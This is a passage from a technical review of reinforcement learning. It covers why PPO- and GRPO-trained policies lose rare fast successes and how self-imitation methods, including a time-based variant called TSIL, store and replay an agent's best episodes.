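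The Meta-World policy instead adds normally distributed variation to one preferred movement. It cannot favour two different movements in the same state, so learning a slow one can pull it away from a fast one. If the fast movement is two standard deviations from the preferred one, its probability density is about 14% of the peak. If the preferred movement shifts one more standard deviation away, the fast movement's density falls to about 1% of the peak.

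### Batches without a fast success

PPO can only reinforce a fast success that appears in the current batch. In Jia and Chen's MiniGrid runs, 32 copies of the grid world run for 32 steps each, so an update covers 1,024 steps. A full-length episode lasts 100 to 720 steps, depending on the task, so an update holds roughly one to ten episodes' worth of steps. If the policy produces a fast success once in 100 episodes, a batch of five episodes has a 95% chance of not including one.

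The much larger Meta-World batches each hold the equivalent of about 1,365 full-length episodes. A batch that size almost always includes a behaviour that occurs in 1 of every 100 episodes, but 87% of the time it has no example of one that occurs in 1 of every 10,000.

These totals combine all the starting positions. Each simulated arm keeps the same starting position and goal throughout training, and the full budget gives it only about 52 full-length attempts. If a fast solution works from just one starting position and has a 1-in-100 chance of appearing in each attempt, the arm has a 59% chance of never producing it. This risk is lower for solutions that work from many positions, because all the arms share one policy.

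When a batch contains no fast success, the critic's accuracy determines how the update changes the probability of one. In the example with two behaviours, an accurate critic gives every slow success an advantage of −0.1, which makes the fast one very slightly more likely. But if the critic's estimate is 5 points too low, as it may be while the policy is improving, every slow success has an advantage of 4.9. PPO then makes slow successes more likely and fast ones less likely, with no fast episode to offset the change. Many PPO programs subtract the batch's average advantage, which cancels an error that is the same in every state but not one that varies between states.

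Plyusov and colleagues analyse the same problem in GRPO, the method without a critic. GRPO compares the attempts in a group of N and learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. Let μ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and τ the chance that it succeeds in some rare way. The chance that a group produces an update but contains no rare success is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term is the chance that no attempt in the group is a rare success. The other two terms remove the groups in which every attempt is an ordinary success or every attempt fails, because those groups produce no update.

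With μ at 0.5 and τ at 0.01, the result is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight and 72% for groups of 32. Groups of two often produce no update, so they do less damage, and very large groups usually include the rare success. Medium-sized groups are the most likely to train the policy on ordinary successes alone.

Plyusov and colleagues also simulated a softmax policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct action rose for every group size. But with medium-sized groups, the policy concentrated on a small share of the correct actions, and most other correct actions became less likely.

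They then trained a language model in groups of eight and reduced the weight of groups with many successes. The average share of maths problems that the model solved at least once in 256 tries rose from 64.1% to 70.3%. These experiments show that a policy can succeed more often overall while losing some of the ways it used to succeed. They don't show how quickly a robot would lose a fast solution, because they gave every correct answer the same reward, whereas a robot gets more reward for a fast success than a slow one.

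### Updates for one state change another

The same network weights produce the arm's movements in every state. An update that improves the policy in a common state therefore also changes it in rare ones, including those along a fast route that the arm seldom takes.

PPO's clipping does little to prevent this, as *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) explains. Clipping applies only to the state where the arm took an action, and doesn't limit how updates for other states change that action's probability. The paper's example has two states, two actions and a network with a single working feature, whose value in the second state is α times its value in the first. Making an action more likely in one state also makes it more likely in the other if α is positive, even past the clipping limit, and less likely if α is negative.

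For example, suppose α is −0.5 and the arm takes the right action in the rare state 90% of the time. If updates raise that action's log-odds by 2 in the common state, they lower them by 1 in the rare state, and the arm then takes the right action there 77% of the time. A fast solution passes through many such states. If it needs the right action at each of 50 steps, lowering the chance per step from 99% to 97% lowers the chance of getting the whole sequence right from 61% to 22%.

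Severe interference can destroy a whole policy. Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, and performance collapsed on three of each. The collapse came sooner when PPO made more passes over each batch. By then most of the units in the network's last hidden layer had stopped responding to the input, so the policy chose almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. Adding a penalty on changes in that layer prevented the collapse on two of the games.

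This failure is more drastic than an arm slowing from inserting the peg at step 30 to inserting it at step 130. Moalla and colleagues found a link between poor features and failed clipping, but they say it holds mainly around a collapse. Interference could still erase a fast route in ordinary training, but their experiments don't measure how often.

Noise in the updates adds to the problem. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared the direction of PPO's updates with a much better estimate based on ten million steps. With about 2,000 steps per update, the usual amount in such experiments then, the two directions matched poorly and sometimes pointed slightly away from each other. The match was worse on harder tasks and later in training, when there is more progress to lose. The simulated robots still kept improving, so noisy updates are not necessarily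 harmful.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that PPO's updates often moved the policy towards lower true reward, even when the updates used far more data. Jia and Chen's MiniGrid updates use about half of those 2,000 steps, and their Meta-World updates use about a hundred times as many. Sampling noise is therefore a likelier cause of forgetting on MiniGrid than on Meta-World. Jia and Chen also deliberately made PPO's updates worse, by adding noise and loosening the clipping, to see which methods would retain their successes.

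### Successes that drop out of the replay buffer

Training can reuse a fast success only while it remains in the replay buffer. The buffer in Joshi and colleagues' SAC runs holds five million steps, or 2.5% of the training budget. If new steps replace the oldest, even the best episode is gone after five million more steps. If they replace random steps instead, about 37% of the episode's steps remain at that point, but they no longer form a complete episode.

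The successful episode has little influence on training even while it is in the buffer. An episode of 50 steps makes up a hundred-thousandth of the buffer, so a random sample of 1,000 steps has about a 1% chance of including any of it. A larger buffer keeps the episode longer but makes each sample less likely to include it.

The policy can keep a fast behaviour after the buffer has evicted the episode that showed it. If the policy has already learned to insert the peg at step 30, new episodes will keep adding fast successes to the buffer. Eviction does the most harm when the policy has produced a fast success only once or twice, because the stored copy may be all that remains of it. PPO does not keep such a copy, whereas self-imitation methods choose which of the agent's own episodes to keep, so a good one can last longer.

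### The best episodes compared with the final policy

In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) measured how far learned policies fall short of the best episodes they generated. A small piece of code records the total reward of every episode during training. The study uses these records to estimate the best performance in three ways:

- the single best episode, which suits tasks without any randomness because replaying its actions gives the same score
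- the average of the top 5% of all episodes
- the average of the top 5% of recent episodes, such as those still in the replay buffer

To compare tasks with different scoring systems, Berseth calculates the gap as

gap = (B − J) / (B − J₀)

where B is one of these estimates, J is the learned policy's average return and J₀ is the starting policy's. A gap of 0 means that the policy matches its best experience, and a gap of 1 means that it has not improved at all.

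Berseth trained PPO and DQN, which learns action values from a replay buffer, with four runs per setting. The tasks included Atari games, simplified Atari games called MinAtar, a lunar lander, a survival game called Craftax and simulated walking robots. The best experience was two to three times as good as what the learned policies achieved. On Atari-5, five games researchers use to represent the full Atari collection, both methods reached only a little over 30% of their best experience's performance.

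The gap varied widely between tasks. On HalfCheetah, a fairly easy running task, PPO nearly matched its best episodes. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are hard to find, the learned policy scored close to zero, although many episodes during training had scored much higher. More training did not close the gaps on the difficult tasks.

Better exploration made the gap larger. When Berseth added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, the policies' scores rose, but the scores of the best episodes rose more. Larger networks had a similar effect. On HalfCheetah, where a small network had no gap, the gap grew as the network went from 4 layers to 256. These results suggest that finding better episodes isn't enough, because the policy also has to learn from them.

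### How much of the gap is luck

The top 5% of episodes will beat the average even if the policy never changes. They average about twice the mean if returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half the mean, and about four times the mean if returns follow an exponential distribution, where most scores are low and a few are very high. If an arm succeeds once in 20 attempts and gets no reward otherwise, its top 5% average 20 times the mean. So luck alone could produce a gap of two to three times.

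Variation in the starting position adds to this. An arm that starts with the peg beside the hole will finish sooner than one that starts across the table, so easy starts would fill the top 5%. Robot episodes should be compared only with others from the same start.

Berseth used versions of MinAtar with no randomness, so repeating the same actions would earn the same score every time. The learned policies still fell well short of their best single episodes. Those episodes could still have involved luck in the choice of actions, because a policy that tries actions at random may once hit on a long series of good ones that it was never likely to repeat.

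Random actions during play also widen the gap. DQN occasionally takes a random action to explore, which can ruin a good run. When Berseth turned these actions off on MinAtar Breakout, the learned policy came close to the average of its top 5% of episodes, so it had learned a good behaviour that the random actions kept interrupting. Berseth reports in a short summary of the work that on the deterministic version of Space Invaders, a large gap to the best single episode remained even without random actions.

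On Atari-5, the top 5% of recent episodes were about as good as the top 5% of all episodes. If the policies had found good behaviour early and then lost it, the best recent episodes should have been clearly worse. The policies still produced high-scoring episodes regularly, which suggests luck or slow learning from good episodes more than forgetting. Eviction from the replay buffer doesn't explain DQN's gap on these games either, because the buffer still held comparably good episodes.

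A direct test for forgetting would compare saved copies of the policy. If a copy from midway through training produced one fast success, a researcher could run that copy and the final policy 1,000 times each from the same start. If the earlier copy repeats the fast success 300 times and the final one five times, training has lost a behaviour the arm once had. If the earlier copy repeats it only once or twice, the original success was mostly luck. The study does not report such a test, so its figure of two to three times measures missed opportunity in general, and the share due to forgetting is unknown.

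### Detachment in Go-Explore

Exploration research has a related idea called detachment, which *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) defines as losing track of interesting areas to explore from. Suppose an agent earns a bonus for visiting new places in a maze that branches left and right. It explores part of the left branch, then happens to spend a long time in the right one. By the time it has used up the bonuses there, it may have forgotten how to reach the unexplored part of the left branch. It also used up the bonuses along the way on its first visit, so none remain to guide it back.

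Detachment can happen before the agent has earned any task reward, whereas the forgetting that Jia and Chen describe happens after a success. In both cases, the agent's only record of a route is its current policy, which later training changes.

Ecoffet and colleagues' solution, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the states the agent has reached and the routes it took. It groups similar states and stores the best route found so far to each group, such as the shortest or the highest-scoring. To explore, it picks a stored state, returns to it and continues from there. In a simulator, it can return instantly by restoring the saved state.

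One test of Go-Explore used a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a given shelf and earned a reward only for doing so. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. Neither plain PPO nor a version with a bonus for new states earned a reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and after further training on those episodes, the arm succeeded in 99% of trials.

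However, Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the failure of the version with a bonus to derailment, not detachment. Derailment happens when an agent's random exploration stops it from returning to a place it has already reached. All 20 runs of that version discovered how to grasp the object, but in 18 of them the arm grasped it at most once for every ten times it touched it. The bonus for grasping was still among the highest available, so the arm still had a strong incentive to grasp. Its random movements apparently made the grasp too hard to repeat. A robot can therefore fail to repeat a fast success even when training has not erased it, much like the Breakout policy with its random actions.

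An archive can also preserve a route that worked only by luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a safe overpass some distance away. By saving its progress after each lucky step, Go-Explore could find a direct route through the traffic, which would replace the overpass route because it is shorter. There might be no policy that can follow the direct route reliably. They suggest recording how often the robot manages to repeat a route before letting it replace a safer one.

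### Forgetting a solution and losing the ability to learn

In this section, forgetting means losing a fast solution while training continues on the same task with the same reward. Researchers more often use the word for forgetting across tasks, as when a network learns to open a drawer, then trains on closing a door and can no longer open the drawer. That network no longer receives training data for the first task. An arm that forgets how to insert a peg quickly is still practising peg insertion, but its policy now produces few fast attempts to learn from.

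Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network becomes less able to learn anything new. Moalla and colleagues measured it by saving copies of a network during training, then giving each copy the same amount of further training to imitate a randomly initialised network. Later copies imitated it less well, and the decline was especially sharp when the policy collapsed. PPO could not recover the lost performance after a collapse.

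A researcher could use the same approach to test whether an arm that has become slow can still learn the fast solution, by training the slow policy directly on recordings of fast insertions and comparing its progress with that of an earlier copy. If both learn equally quickly, the arm has lost the behaviour but kept the ability to learn it. If the slow policy barely improves, more examples will not be enough and the network itself needs fixing, for instance with a penalty like the one that prevented collapse on the two Atari games. The policies that Jia and Chen describe forget and relearn the same success, so they can evidently still learn, and replaying their own fast episodes could help them.

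## Self-imitation: learning from the agent's own best episodes

Self-imitation learning (SIL) stores past episodes, which PPO would discard, and trains the policy to repeat the actions that led to higher returns than the critic predicted. *Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to help with exploration.

The motivating example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must pick up a key and use it to open a door. An agent trained by a standard method often picked up the key but never learned to do so consistently, so it had few chances to discover the reward for opening the door. With self-imitation, the agent learned to fetch the key soon after it first did so by chance, and then learned to open the door.

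### The algorithm

SIL runs alongside an ordinary method that has a policy and a critic. Oh and colleagues mostly used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO without the clipping. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program updates both networks on this fresh experience in the usual way.
2. When an episode ends, the program calculates the return R from each step to the end of the episode.
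3. It stores the state, action and return for each step in a replay buffer.
4. It draws a sample of stored steps and updates both networks again, using only steps whose return is above the critic's current estimate.

The last step reduces two losses:

policy loss = −log π(a|s) · (R − V(s))₊

critic loss = ½ · ((R − V(s))₊)²

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the stored action a in state s, and V(s) is the critic's estimate. The small plus sign means a negative gap counts as zero. Reducing the policy loss makes the stored action more likely, and reducing the critic loss raises V(s) towards the stored return.

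Suppose an arm receives only the success reward and usually inserts the peg at step 130, so the critic's estimated return is about 52. A stored success at step 30 has a return of 86, which is 34 above the estimate, so SIL makes the first action of that episode more likely and raises the critic's estimate for the starting state. A stored failure has a return of zero and changes nothing, whereas PPO would make the actions in a failure less likely.

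Most stored steps have no positive gap, so the program draws steps with larger gaps more often. This greatly strengthens the push towards rare behaviours. In the earlier example, where the policy produces a fast success in 1% of episodes, the expected push on that behaviour's score was only 0.099. If the buffer contains a fast success, SIL can draw it every time, because the slow successes fall just below the critic's estimate and so have no positive gap. Each draw then gives a push of about 9.8, roughly 100 times as strong. When Oh and colleagues combined SIL with PPO, they gave the SIL losses a weight of 0.1, which would still make the push about ten times as strong as it was without SIL.

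### Why a past return can serve as a target

The optimal value of an action, Q*(s, a), is the highest average return an agent can get after taking action a in state s. No policy can average more than this, so the average return of any past policy is a lower bound on it. If the task has no randomness, repeating the same actions would give the same return, and even a single stored return satisfies

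R ≤ Q*(s, a)

When a stored return is higher than the program's estimate of the action's value, the estimate must be too low. A lower return doesn't prove that the estimate is too high, because the agent may have taken a good action and then made mistakes later, so self-imitation ignores negative gaps.

To get from this bound to the two losses, Oh and colleagues add a bonus for varied actions, with a weight of α. Under the best policy for the combined objective, the values and probabilities satisfy

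Q(s, a) = V(s) + α · log π(a|s)

Raising the estimate of Q therefore means raising the critic's estimate, the action's probability, or both. As α shrinks towards zero, the two parts take the form of the critic loss and the policy loss.

The argument explains the form of the losses but not their relative weights. A small α would make the policy loss count for much less than the critic loss, but the Atari experiments weighted the policy loss 100 times as heavily as the critic loss. Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that SIL has no strong theoretical connection to PPO, the method that most of the robot experiments use.

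### The original experiments

The first test was a small grid world where the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and collect a treasure. A2C spent a long time stuck on a policy that opened the door but did not collect the treasure. Agents with SIL learned faster than both A2C and an agent with only a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

A second version added a 50-step limit and two apples near the start, worth 1 point each. Many agents learned to collect only the apples. Only agents with both SIL and the exploration bonus consistently learned to collect everything, because the bonus made them more likely to find the treasure and SIL helped them repeat the discovery.

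Oh and colleagues then tested SIL on seven Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. The table compares SIL's scores without an exploration bonus to the best scores among three methods that used one.

| Game | A2C with SIL | Best method with an exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,500 | 273 |
| Private Eye | 8,684 | 200 |
| Gravitar | 2,722 | 1,600 |
| Frostbite | 6,439 | 5,214 |
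| Hero | 33,069 | 28,000 |
| Freeway | 34 | 33 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,400 |

In Venture, the agent never earned a reward during training, so it had nothing to imitate. Some of the other scores depended heavily on the settings. A separate experiment on 49 games corrected more strongly for the uneven sampling of stored steps. There, SIL scored 1,100 on Montezuma's Revenge and 661 on Private Eye, still beating the exploration methods on both. Across all 49 games, SIL improved on A2C in 35 and raised the median score from 96.1% to 138.7% of human performance.

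The gains were smaller on simulated robots with dense rewards, where adding SIL to PPO helped on three of six tasks. Oh and colleagues then delayed the rewards, giving the agent the accumulated total every 20 steps. PPO did worse with and without SIL, but SIL's lead over plain PPO grew. They suggest that with dense rewards an agent rarely has an episode far better than its usual ones, so it has less to gain from copying its best.

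### How replay counters forgetting

Once a policy has drifted away from a fast success, it gives the actions in that episode a low probability. Many methods that learn from old data weight each stored action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. If an arm used to choose a movement half the time and now chooses it 1% of the time, this ratio is 0.02, so the stored episode has almost no effect on training when it would be most useful.

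SIL leaves the ratio out. Oh and colleagues trained a version of A2C that included the ratio and sampled good steps with the same priority as SIL does. Its median score was 46.8% of human performance, about half that of plain A2C, and they suspect the ratio was the cause.

SIL can also respond when a behaviour starts to disappear. While the arm reliably inserts the peg at step 30, the critic's estimate stays near 86 and SIL adds nothing. If the arm slows to step 130, training on fresh experience lowers the estimate towards 52. The gap reopens, and SIL replays the fast success again.

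Self-imitation can learn from an episode only while it is still in the buffer. The Atari buffer held 100,000 steps, or 0.2% of the 50 million in a training run. The PPO version's buffer held 50,000 steps, or about 24 batches. The original algorithm selects which steps to replay but stores every episode, so the best ones stay in the buffer no longer than the rest.

These experiments also don't test forgetting directly. The agent that kept finding the key in Montezuma's Revenge may never have learned to fetch it. If so, SIL helped it learn from a rare success rather than retain behavior it had already learned.

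### SIL does not correct the reward

SIL ranks experience by return, so any fault in the reward affects what it imitates. With a dense reward of 1 per step, the success at step 130 has a higher return than the one at step 30 (147.9 against 114.0). If the critic's value estimate at the start of an episode is 120, SIL imitates the start of the slow success but not the start of the quick one. An arm trained this way could settle into slow behaviour sooner than with PPO alone.

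When the only reward is a discounted one for success, SIL favours faster successes. It can therefore help an arm that is slow because it failed to learn a faster solution, but it can make an arm even slower if the reward favours delay.

### Lucky episodes and poor early solutions

The lower-bound argument holds only for tasks without randomness. In the earlier example of the arm carrying a glass, the arm drops the glass half the time when it hurries, so hurrying has a lower average return than moving carefully, but each hurried success has a higher return than a careful one. SIL copies the hurried successes and ignores the drops, so it makes the arm more likely to hurry, even though hurrying is worse on average. The ordinary updates have the opposite effect, and the outcome depends on how heavily the program weights SIL.

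Gangwani, Liu and Peng (2018) acknowledge this problem with their own version of self-imitation in *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies*. Their example is a choice between two levers that give rewards at random, one slightly more often than the other. If the levers give rewards 50% and 60% of the time and the agent tries them equally often, about 45% of its stored wins come from the worse lever, so copying those wins gives little guidance about which lever to pull.

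They concede two other limits. An agent that never reaches a goal has nothing useful to copy, as happened in Venture. And an agent that finds a poor goal early may fill its store with episodes that lead there, then keep returning because it copies them. Oh and colleagues saw signs of this in two Atari games, where SIL learned quickly at first and then got stuck. It scored 31,309 on Star Gunner, compared with 57,372 for plain A2C, and 311 on James Bond, compared with 399. Making fewer SIL updates, or giving them less weight later in training, fixed the problem on such games.

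Gangwani and colleagues' solution is to train several agents and push them apart. Each agent keeps the ten episodes with the highest total reward. Two learned functions estimate how often its current behaviour and its stored episodes visit each combination of state and action, and the agent earns a reward for resembling the stored episodes:

reward = −log( d / (d + d*) )

where d is the estimate for current behaviour and d* the estimate for the stored episodes. The program combines this with the task's own reward. Eight agents train together, and the program measures the similarity of any two as

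similarity = exp(−D/T)

where D measures how much their behaviour differs and T is a constant. Each update moves an agent towards behaviour that earned high rewards for it and for similar agents, and also away from the other agents. The second part weakens as training goes on.

The test used a maze with two rewarding areas. The nearer one gave 1 point per step and the other, behind a wall, gave 10. Eight separate self-imitating agents got stuck at the nearer area, but when they were also pushed to be diverse, several reached the better one. Eight separate PPO agents also got stuck, so self-imitation was not the only cause.

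A simulated hopper gave a clearer example of a store filling with poor episodes. The robot earned a small bonus for staying upright, and a reward for moving forward only after it had passed a certain distance. Without the push for diversity, the robot stood still or leaned in every stored episode, collecting the bonus. Agents trained with that push found better episodes to imitate and scored higher, although these results average only three runs and count only the best of the eight agents in each.

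Diversity is a weaker protection against luck, because each agent can still copy lucky wins. It only makes it more likely that at least one of the eight agents prefers the better lever. In another experiment, Gangwani and colleagues hid 90% of the rewards at random, and a single self-imitating agent still scored 4,136 on a simulated humanoid, against 1,159 for PPO. But that kind of randomness mostly averages out over a long episode. If an episode has 1,000 equal rewards, hiding 90% of them at random makes the total vary by only about 10%. Whether a hurried arm drops the glass depends on a single chance event, which does not average out.

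Their reward for resemblance has the same form as the positive imitation reward in Kostrikov and colleagues' study. It therefore suits a walking robot that has to stay upright, but it could encourage an arm to delay if success ends the episode. When the task's rewards came only at the end of each episode, self-imitation raised the humanoid's score from 532 to 3,602. With the usual dense rewards, the humanoid scored 3,339 with self-imitation and 4,149 with PPO, although self-imitation did better on four of the six tasks.

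### What the variants store

Later methods differ mainly in which episodes they keep and how they use them. *Episodic Self-Imitation Learning with Hindsight* (Dai, Liu and Bharath, 2020) turns failed attempts into examples of success at a different goal. *Self-Imitation Learning for Robot Tasks with Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (Chen and Lin, 2020) replaces the task's rewards with constants. *Match or Replay* (Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal, 2026) changes the data that PPO trains on. *Repetition as Reinforcement* (Yamani, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adapts SAC by making the robot perform its best episode again.

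| Method | What it keeps | How it ranks experience | How it uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Recent steps | Return above the critic's estimate | Copies the actions |
| Gangwani and colleagues | Ten best episodes | Total reward | Rewards similar behaviour |
| Dai and colleagues | Current batch only | Gain in return from changing the goal | Copies the actions |
| Chen and Lin | Best episodes, up to 50,000 steps | Total reward | Gives each step a reward of 1 |
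| Chaudhary and colleagues, MATCH | States from the best episode | Total reward | Trains more often on similar new steps |
| Chaudhary and colleagues, REPLAY | Ten best episodes | Total reward | Gives them to PPO as if they were new |
| Yamani and colleagues | Actions from the best episode | Total reward | Performs them again |

Most of these methods rank episodes by total undiscounted reward, which makes it harder for a quick success to be stored. In the peg example with a dense reward of 1 per step, the slow success totals 230 points, the failed episode that hovers until time runs out totals 150, and the quick success totals 130. A store with room for two episodes would keep the slow success and the failure. With only a success reward, both successes total 100, so they tie. A minimum-time reward would rank the quick success first.

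### Changing the goal or the reward

Dai and colleagues' method suits tasks where the goal varies, such as pushing a block to a given spot. If the arm pushes the block to the wrong place, the method treats that place as the goal and recalculates the rewards. It then trains the policy to take the same actions when given that goal, using only the steps whose return went up. Dai and colleagues tested the method on four tasks for a simulated Fetch robot arm, with a reward of −1 at every step when the goal wasn't met. The table shows average success rates at the end of training.

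| Task | PPO | PPO with SIL | PPO with SIL and changed goals | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100% | 22.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Push | 7.0% | 7.1% | 6.6% | 98.4% |
| Pick and place | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 98.6% |
| Slide | 7.7% | 1.1% | 27.6% | 81.2% |

Ordinary SIL made little difference on pushing or on picking and placing, where the arm already rarely succeeded, and it slowed learning badly on the easy reaching task. Selecting steps by their gain in return helped on most tasks. Without this selection, the success rate rose and then fell, except on the sliding task, where using every changed episode worked better. Because the method uses only current episodes, it can help an arm reach its first successes but cannot recover a success that the policy has lost.

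Chen and Lin train SAC from two buffers. One holds all recent experience, with every step given a reward of 0, and the other holds the best episodes, with every step given a reward of 1. Each training batch draws equally from both. The method needs only the total reward of each episode. On five simulated robots rewarded at the end of each episode, ordinary SAC learned nothing in two million steps, while their method reached high scores on all five.

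Performance depended on the size of the second buffer. On the humanoid, the method scored more than 7,000 when the buffer could hold 20,000 to 100,000 steps, but only about 5,000 when it could hold a million, because poor early episodes stayed in the buffer and the agent kept learning from them. When the buffer could hold only 10,000 steps, or about ten full episodes, the agent learned more slowly at first.

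A constant reward per step can also favour delay. If success ends the episode and no reward follows, copying a stored 30-step success earns at most about 26 points at their discount factor of 0.99, while copying a 130-step success earns up to about 73. This problem did not arise for their walking and jumping robots, which had to keep moving for as long as possible.

### Results from 2026

Chaudhary and colleagues use MATCH for dense rewards and REPLAY for sparse ones. MATCH compares the states in each new episode with those in the best episode so far by calculating the least total movement needed to turn one set of states into the other. PPO then trains more often on the new steps that best match that episode. MATCH never trains on the best episode's actions, so it cannot restore a fast route that the arm no longer takes.

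REPLAY does use old actions. In most of the sparse-reward tests, PPO trained on a stored success 30% of the time and on a new episode otherwise. PPO is designed for data from the current policy, so the stored episodes introduce some bias, though Chaudhary and colleagues report that training stayed stable. REPLAY learned faster than plain PPO in mazes and in simulated arenas where the agent had a limited first-person view. In the arenas, PPO had some early successes but failed to build on them. Chaudhary and colleagues say that its updates "overwrite past successes", which Jia and Chen call forgetting. But Chaudhary and colleagues did not check whether earlier copies of the policy could repeat those successes, so slow learning could also explain the result. An adapted version of ordinary SIL did worse than PPO in the arenas.

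They report most of these comparisons as learning curves, but give final scores for three Atari games, where they added REPLAY to a method with an exploration bonus. The score rose from 3,906 to 4,363 on Gravitar and from 3,282 to 3,589 on Solaris, but fell from 1,859 to 1,813 on Venture. The scores without REPLAY come from an earlier paper, so differences in the programs may explain some of the change. In tests with different amounts of imitation, a small share usually worked best, and too much led to worse policies.

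*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin et al., 2026) applies self-imitation to language-model agents. Its method, SPEAR, combines self-imitation with gradually changing exploration. Compared with GRPO alone, SPEAR raised success rates by up to 16.1% on the ALFWorld benchmark and 20.7% on WebShop.

In Yamani and colleagues' method, Instant Episode Repetition, when an episode sets a new record for total reward, the robot repeats the same sequence of actions in the next few episodes instead of following its policy. The results go into the replay buffer for ordinary training. The researchers added repetition to SAC and to TD3, which also uses a replay buffer, and tested each on eight simulated tasks. Each method did better with repetition on six of them. Ordinary SIL was less consistent and sometimes did worse than plain SAC.

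Three repetitions worked best, increasing the area under the learning curve by 10.66% on average. Yamani and colleagues chose three from seven settings using the same eight tasks on which they measured this gain, so the gain on a new task might be smaller. Repetition also helped a real gripper learn to move a cube sideways while holding it in the air, and it helped SAC more than TD3.

Repeating an episode gives some protection against luck. If an arm moves hastily and sets a record by luck, the repetitions will probably include some dropped glasses, and SAC can learn from those failures. But the robot repeats an episode only when that episode sets a record, so if the policy later loses the behaviour, nothing prompts the robot to perform it again. The published procedure also starts the record at zero, so with a reward of −1 per step, no episode would ever count as a record.

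The repeated actions do not adjust to the new starting position. This may work for a walking robot that always starts in nearly the same pose, but the movements that insert a peg from one position will usually miss the hole from another. There is also only one record for all starting positions, so a high score from an easy start can prevent the robot from ever repeating its best attempt from a harder one.

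## Temporal self-imitation: how it selects and copies fast successes

Most self-imitation methods rank episodes by total reward, so a slow success can push a quick one out of the store. TSIL ranks successes by completion time and keeps a separate record for each starting position. Jia and Chen built it on PPO, adding two inputs, a larger success reward and a self-imitation loss. Each round of training has five steps:

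1. The simulated arms act under the current policy, each with its own target time.
2. The program adds new successes to a store that holds the five fastest for each starting position.
3. It recalculates the rewards of the stored episodes under the current targets.
4. It updates the policy and critic on the new batch and on a sample from the store.
5. It lowers the target wherever an arm has beaten it.

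### A target for each starting configuration

A configuration is the starting positions of the objects, the goal and the robot in a task. In MTBench's randomised settings, Joshi and colleagues change the object and goal positions at every reset. Jia and Chen instead fix one configuration for each of their 6,400 simulated arms. Every attempt by an arm then starts from the same configuration, so its completion times are comparable.

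The temporal target D is the shortest completion time so far for a configuration. It starts at the horizon of 150 steps, and after each round the program sets

D(new) = min( D(old), fastest success in this round )

An arm's target can fall but never rise. If the arm succeeds at steps 130 and 90 in one round, its target falls to 90. If it doesn't succeed in a round, the target stays the same.

If all arms shared one target, the arm with the easiest start would set it. Suppose one arm starts with the peg beside the hole and can finish in 10 steps, while another needs at least 40. With a target of 10, even the second arm's best attempt would take four times as long as the target. *Towards Improving Exploration in Self-Imitation Learning using Intrinsic Motivation* (2022) describes a similar problem in games whose layout changes from level to level. An agent can fill its store with episodes from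 easy levels and fail to learn the rest. In one example, after 20,000 training episodes, the agent was storing and imitating episodes from only one level.

### Elapsed time and the target as inputs

The policy and critic receive the elapsed time and the current target in addition to the usual 39 numbers. The program divides both by the maximum episode length, so at step 75 with a target of 30 they are 0.5 and 0.2.

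TSIL needs these inputs because its success reward depends on how long the arm has taken and on a record from earlier episodes, as well as on the current state. Meta-World's designers, by contrast, wanted their dense rewards to depend only on the current state, according to McLean and colleagues. Without the extra inputs, the critic would receive the same information about an arm beside the hole at step 30 and at step 130, although success is worth less at step 130. It would have to average the two values. Pardo and colleagues warn about this problem when time affects the return but is missing from the input.

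The target is not a deadline. An arm that misses it carries on until it succeeds or reaches step 150.

### The success reward

An arm that succeeds after T steps receives

R · [ 1 + min(D/T, 1) ]

where R is the basic success reward of 100. Finishing on or before the target earns 200. With a target of 30, finishing at step 60 earns 150 and finishing at step 130 earns about 123. The reward never falls below 100, so a late success is still worth having.

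Because the bonus has a maximum, beating the target earns no more than matching it, apart from the effect of discounting. Suppose the arm has only ever inserted the peg at step 130, so its target is 130. Successes at step 30 and step 130 would both earn a bonus of 200. With a dense reward c of 1 per step, both would also have a return of exactly 200 from the start of the episode, so the reward would not favor the faster one. The arm has to find the fast success by chance. Once it does, the target drops to 30 and the return from the slow success falls to 159.9.

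The table recalculates the three peg attempts using a target of 30. The numbers are the published equation applied to the example, not experimental results, and include only rewards up to step 150.

| Episode | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at step 30 | 172.1 | 200.0 | 227.9 |
| Success at step 130 | 64.1 | 159.9 | 255.7 |
| Hovering to step 150 | 0 | 105.7 | 211.4 |

At c = 1, the quick success now has a return about 40 points higher than the slow one. With the ordinary success reward, its return was 34 points lower. The order now flips near c = 1.59 instead of 0.5, so at c = 2 the slow success still has the higher return. TSIL therefore penalizes delay more but cannot guarantee that the faster success has the higher return.

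Hovering sets a stricter limit on c. Jia and Chen's program adds an estimate of later reward when it cuts off an episode, so at c = 1 hovering is worth 200 points, the same as finishing on target. Above c = 1, an arm that never finishes earns more than one that matches its record.

The protection also weakens once an arm is late. At c = 0.8 and a target of 30, an arm that reaches the hole at step 60 can finish for 150 points. Waiting one more step would lose about 1.6 points and gain only 0.8, but hovering forever is worth 160, so the arm does best by never finishing. With the ordinary reward, one rule covered waits of any length, whereas here a short wait lowers the return and an endless one raises it.

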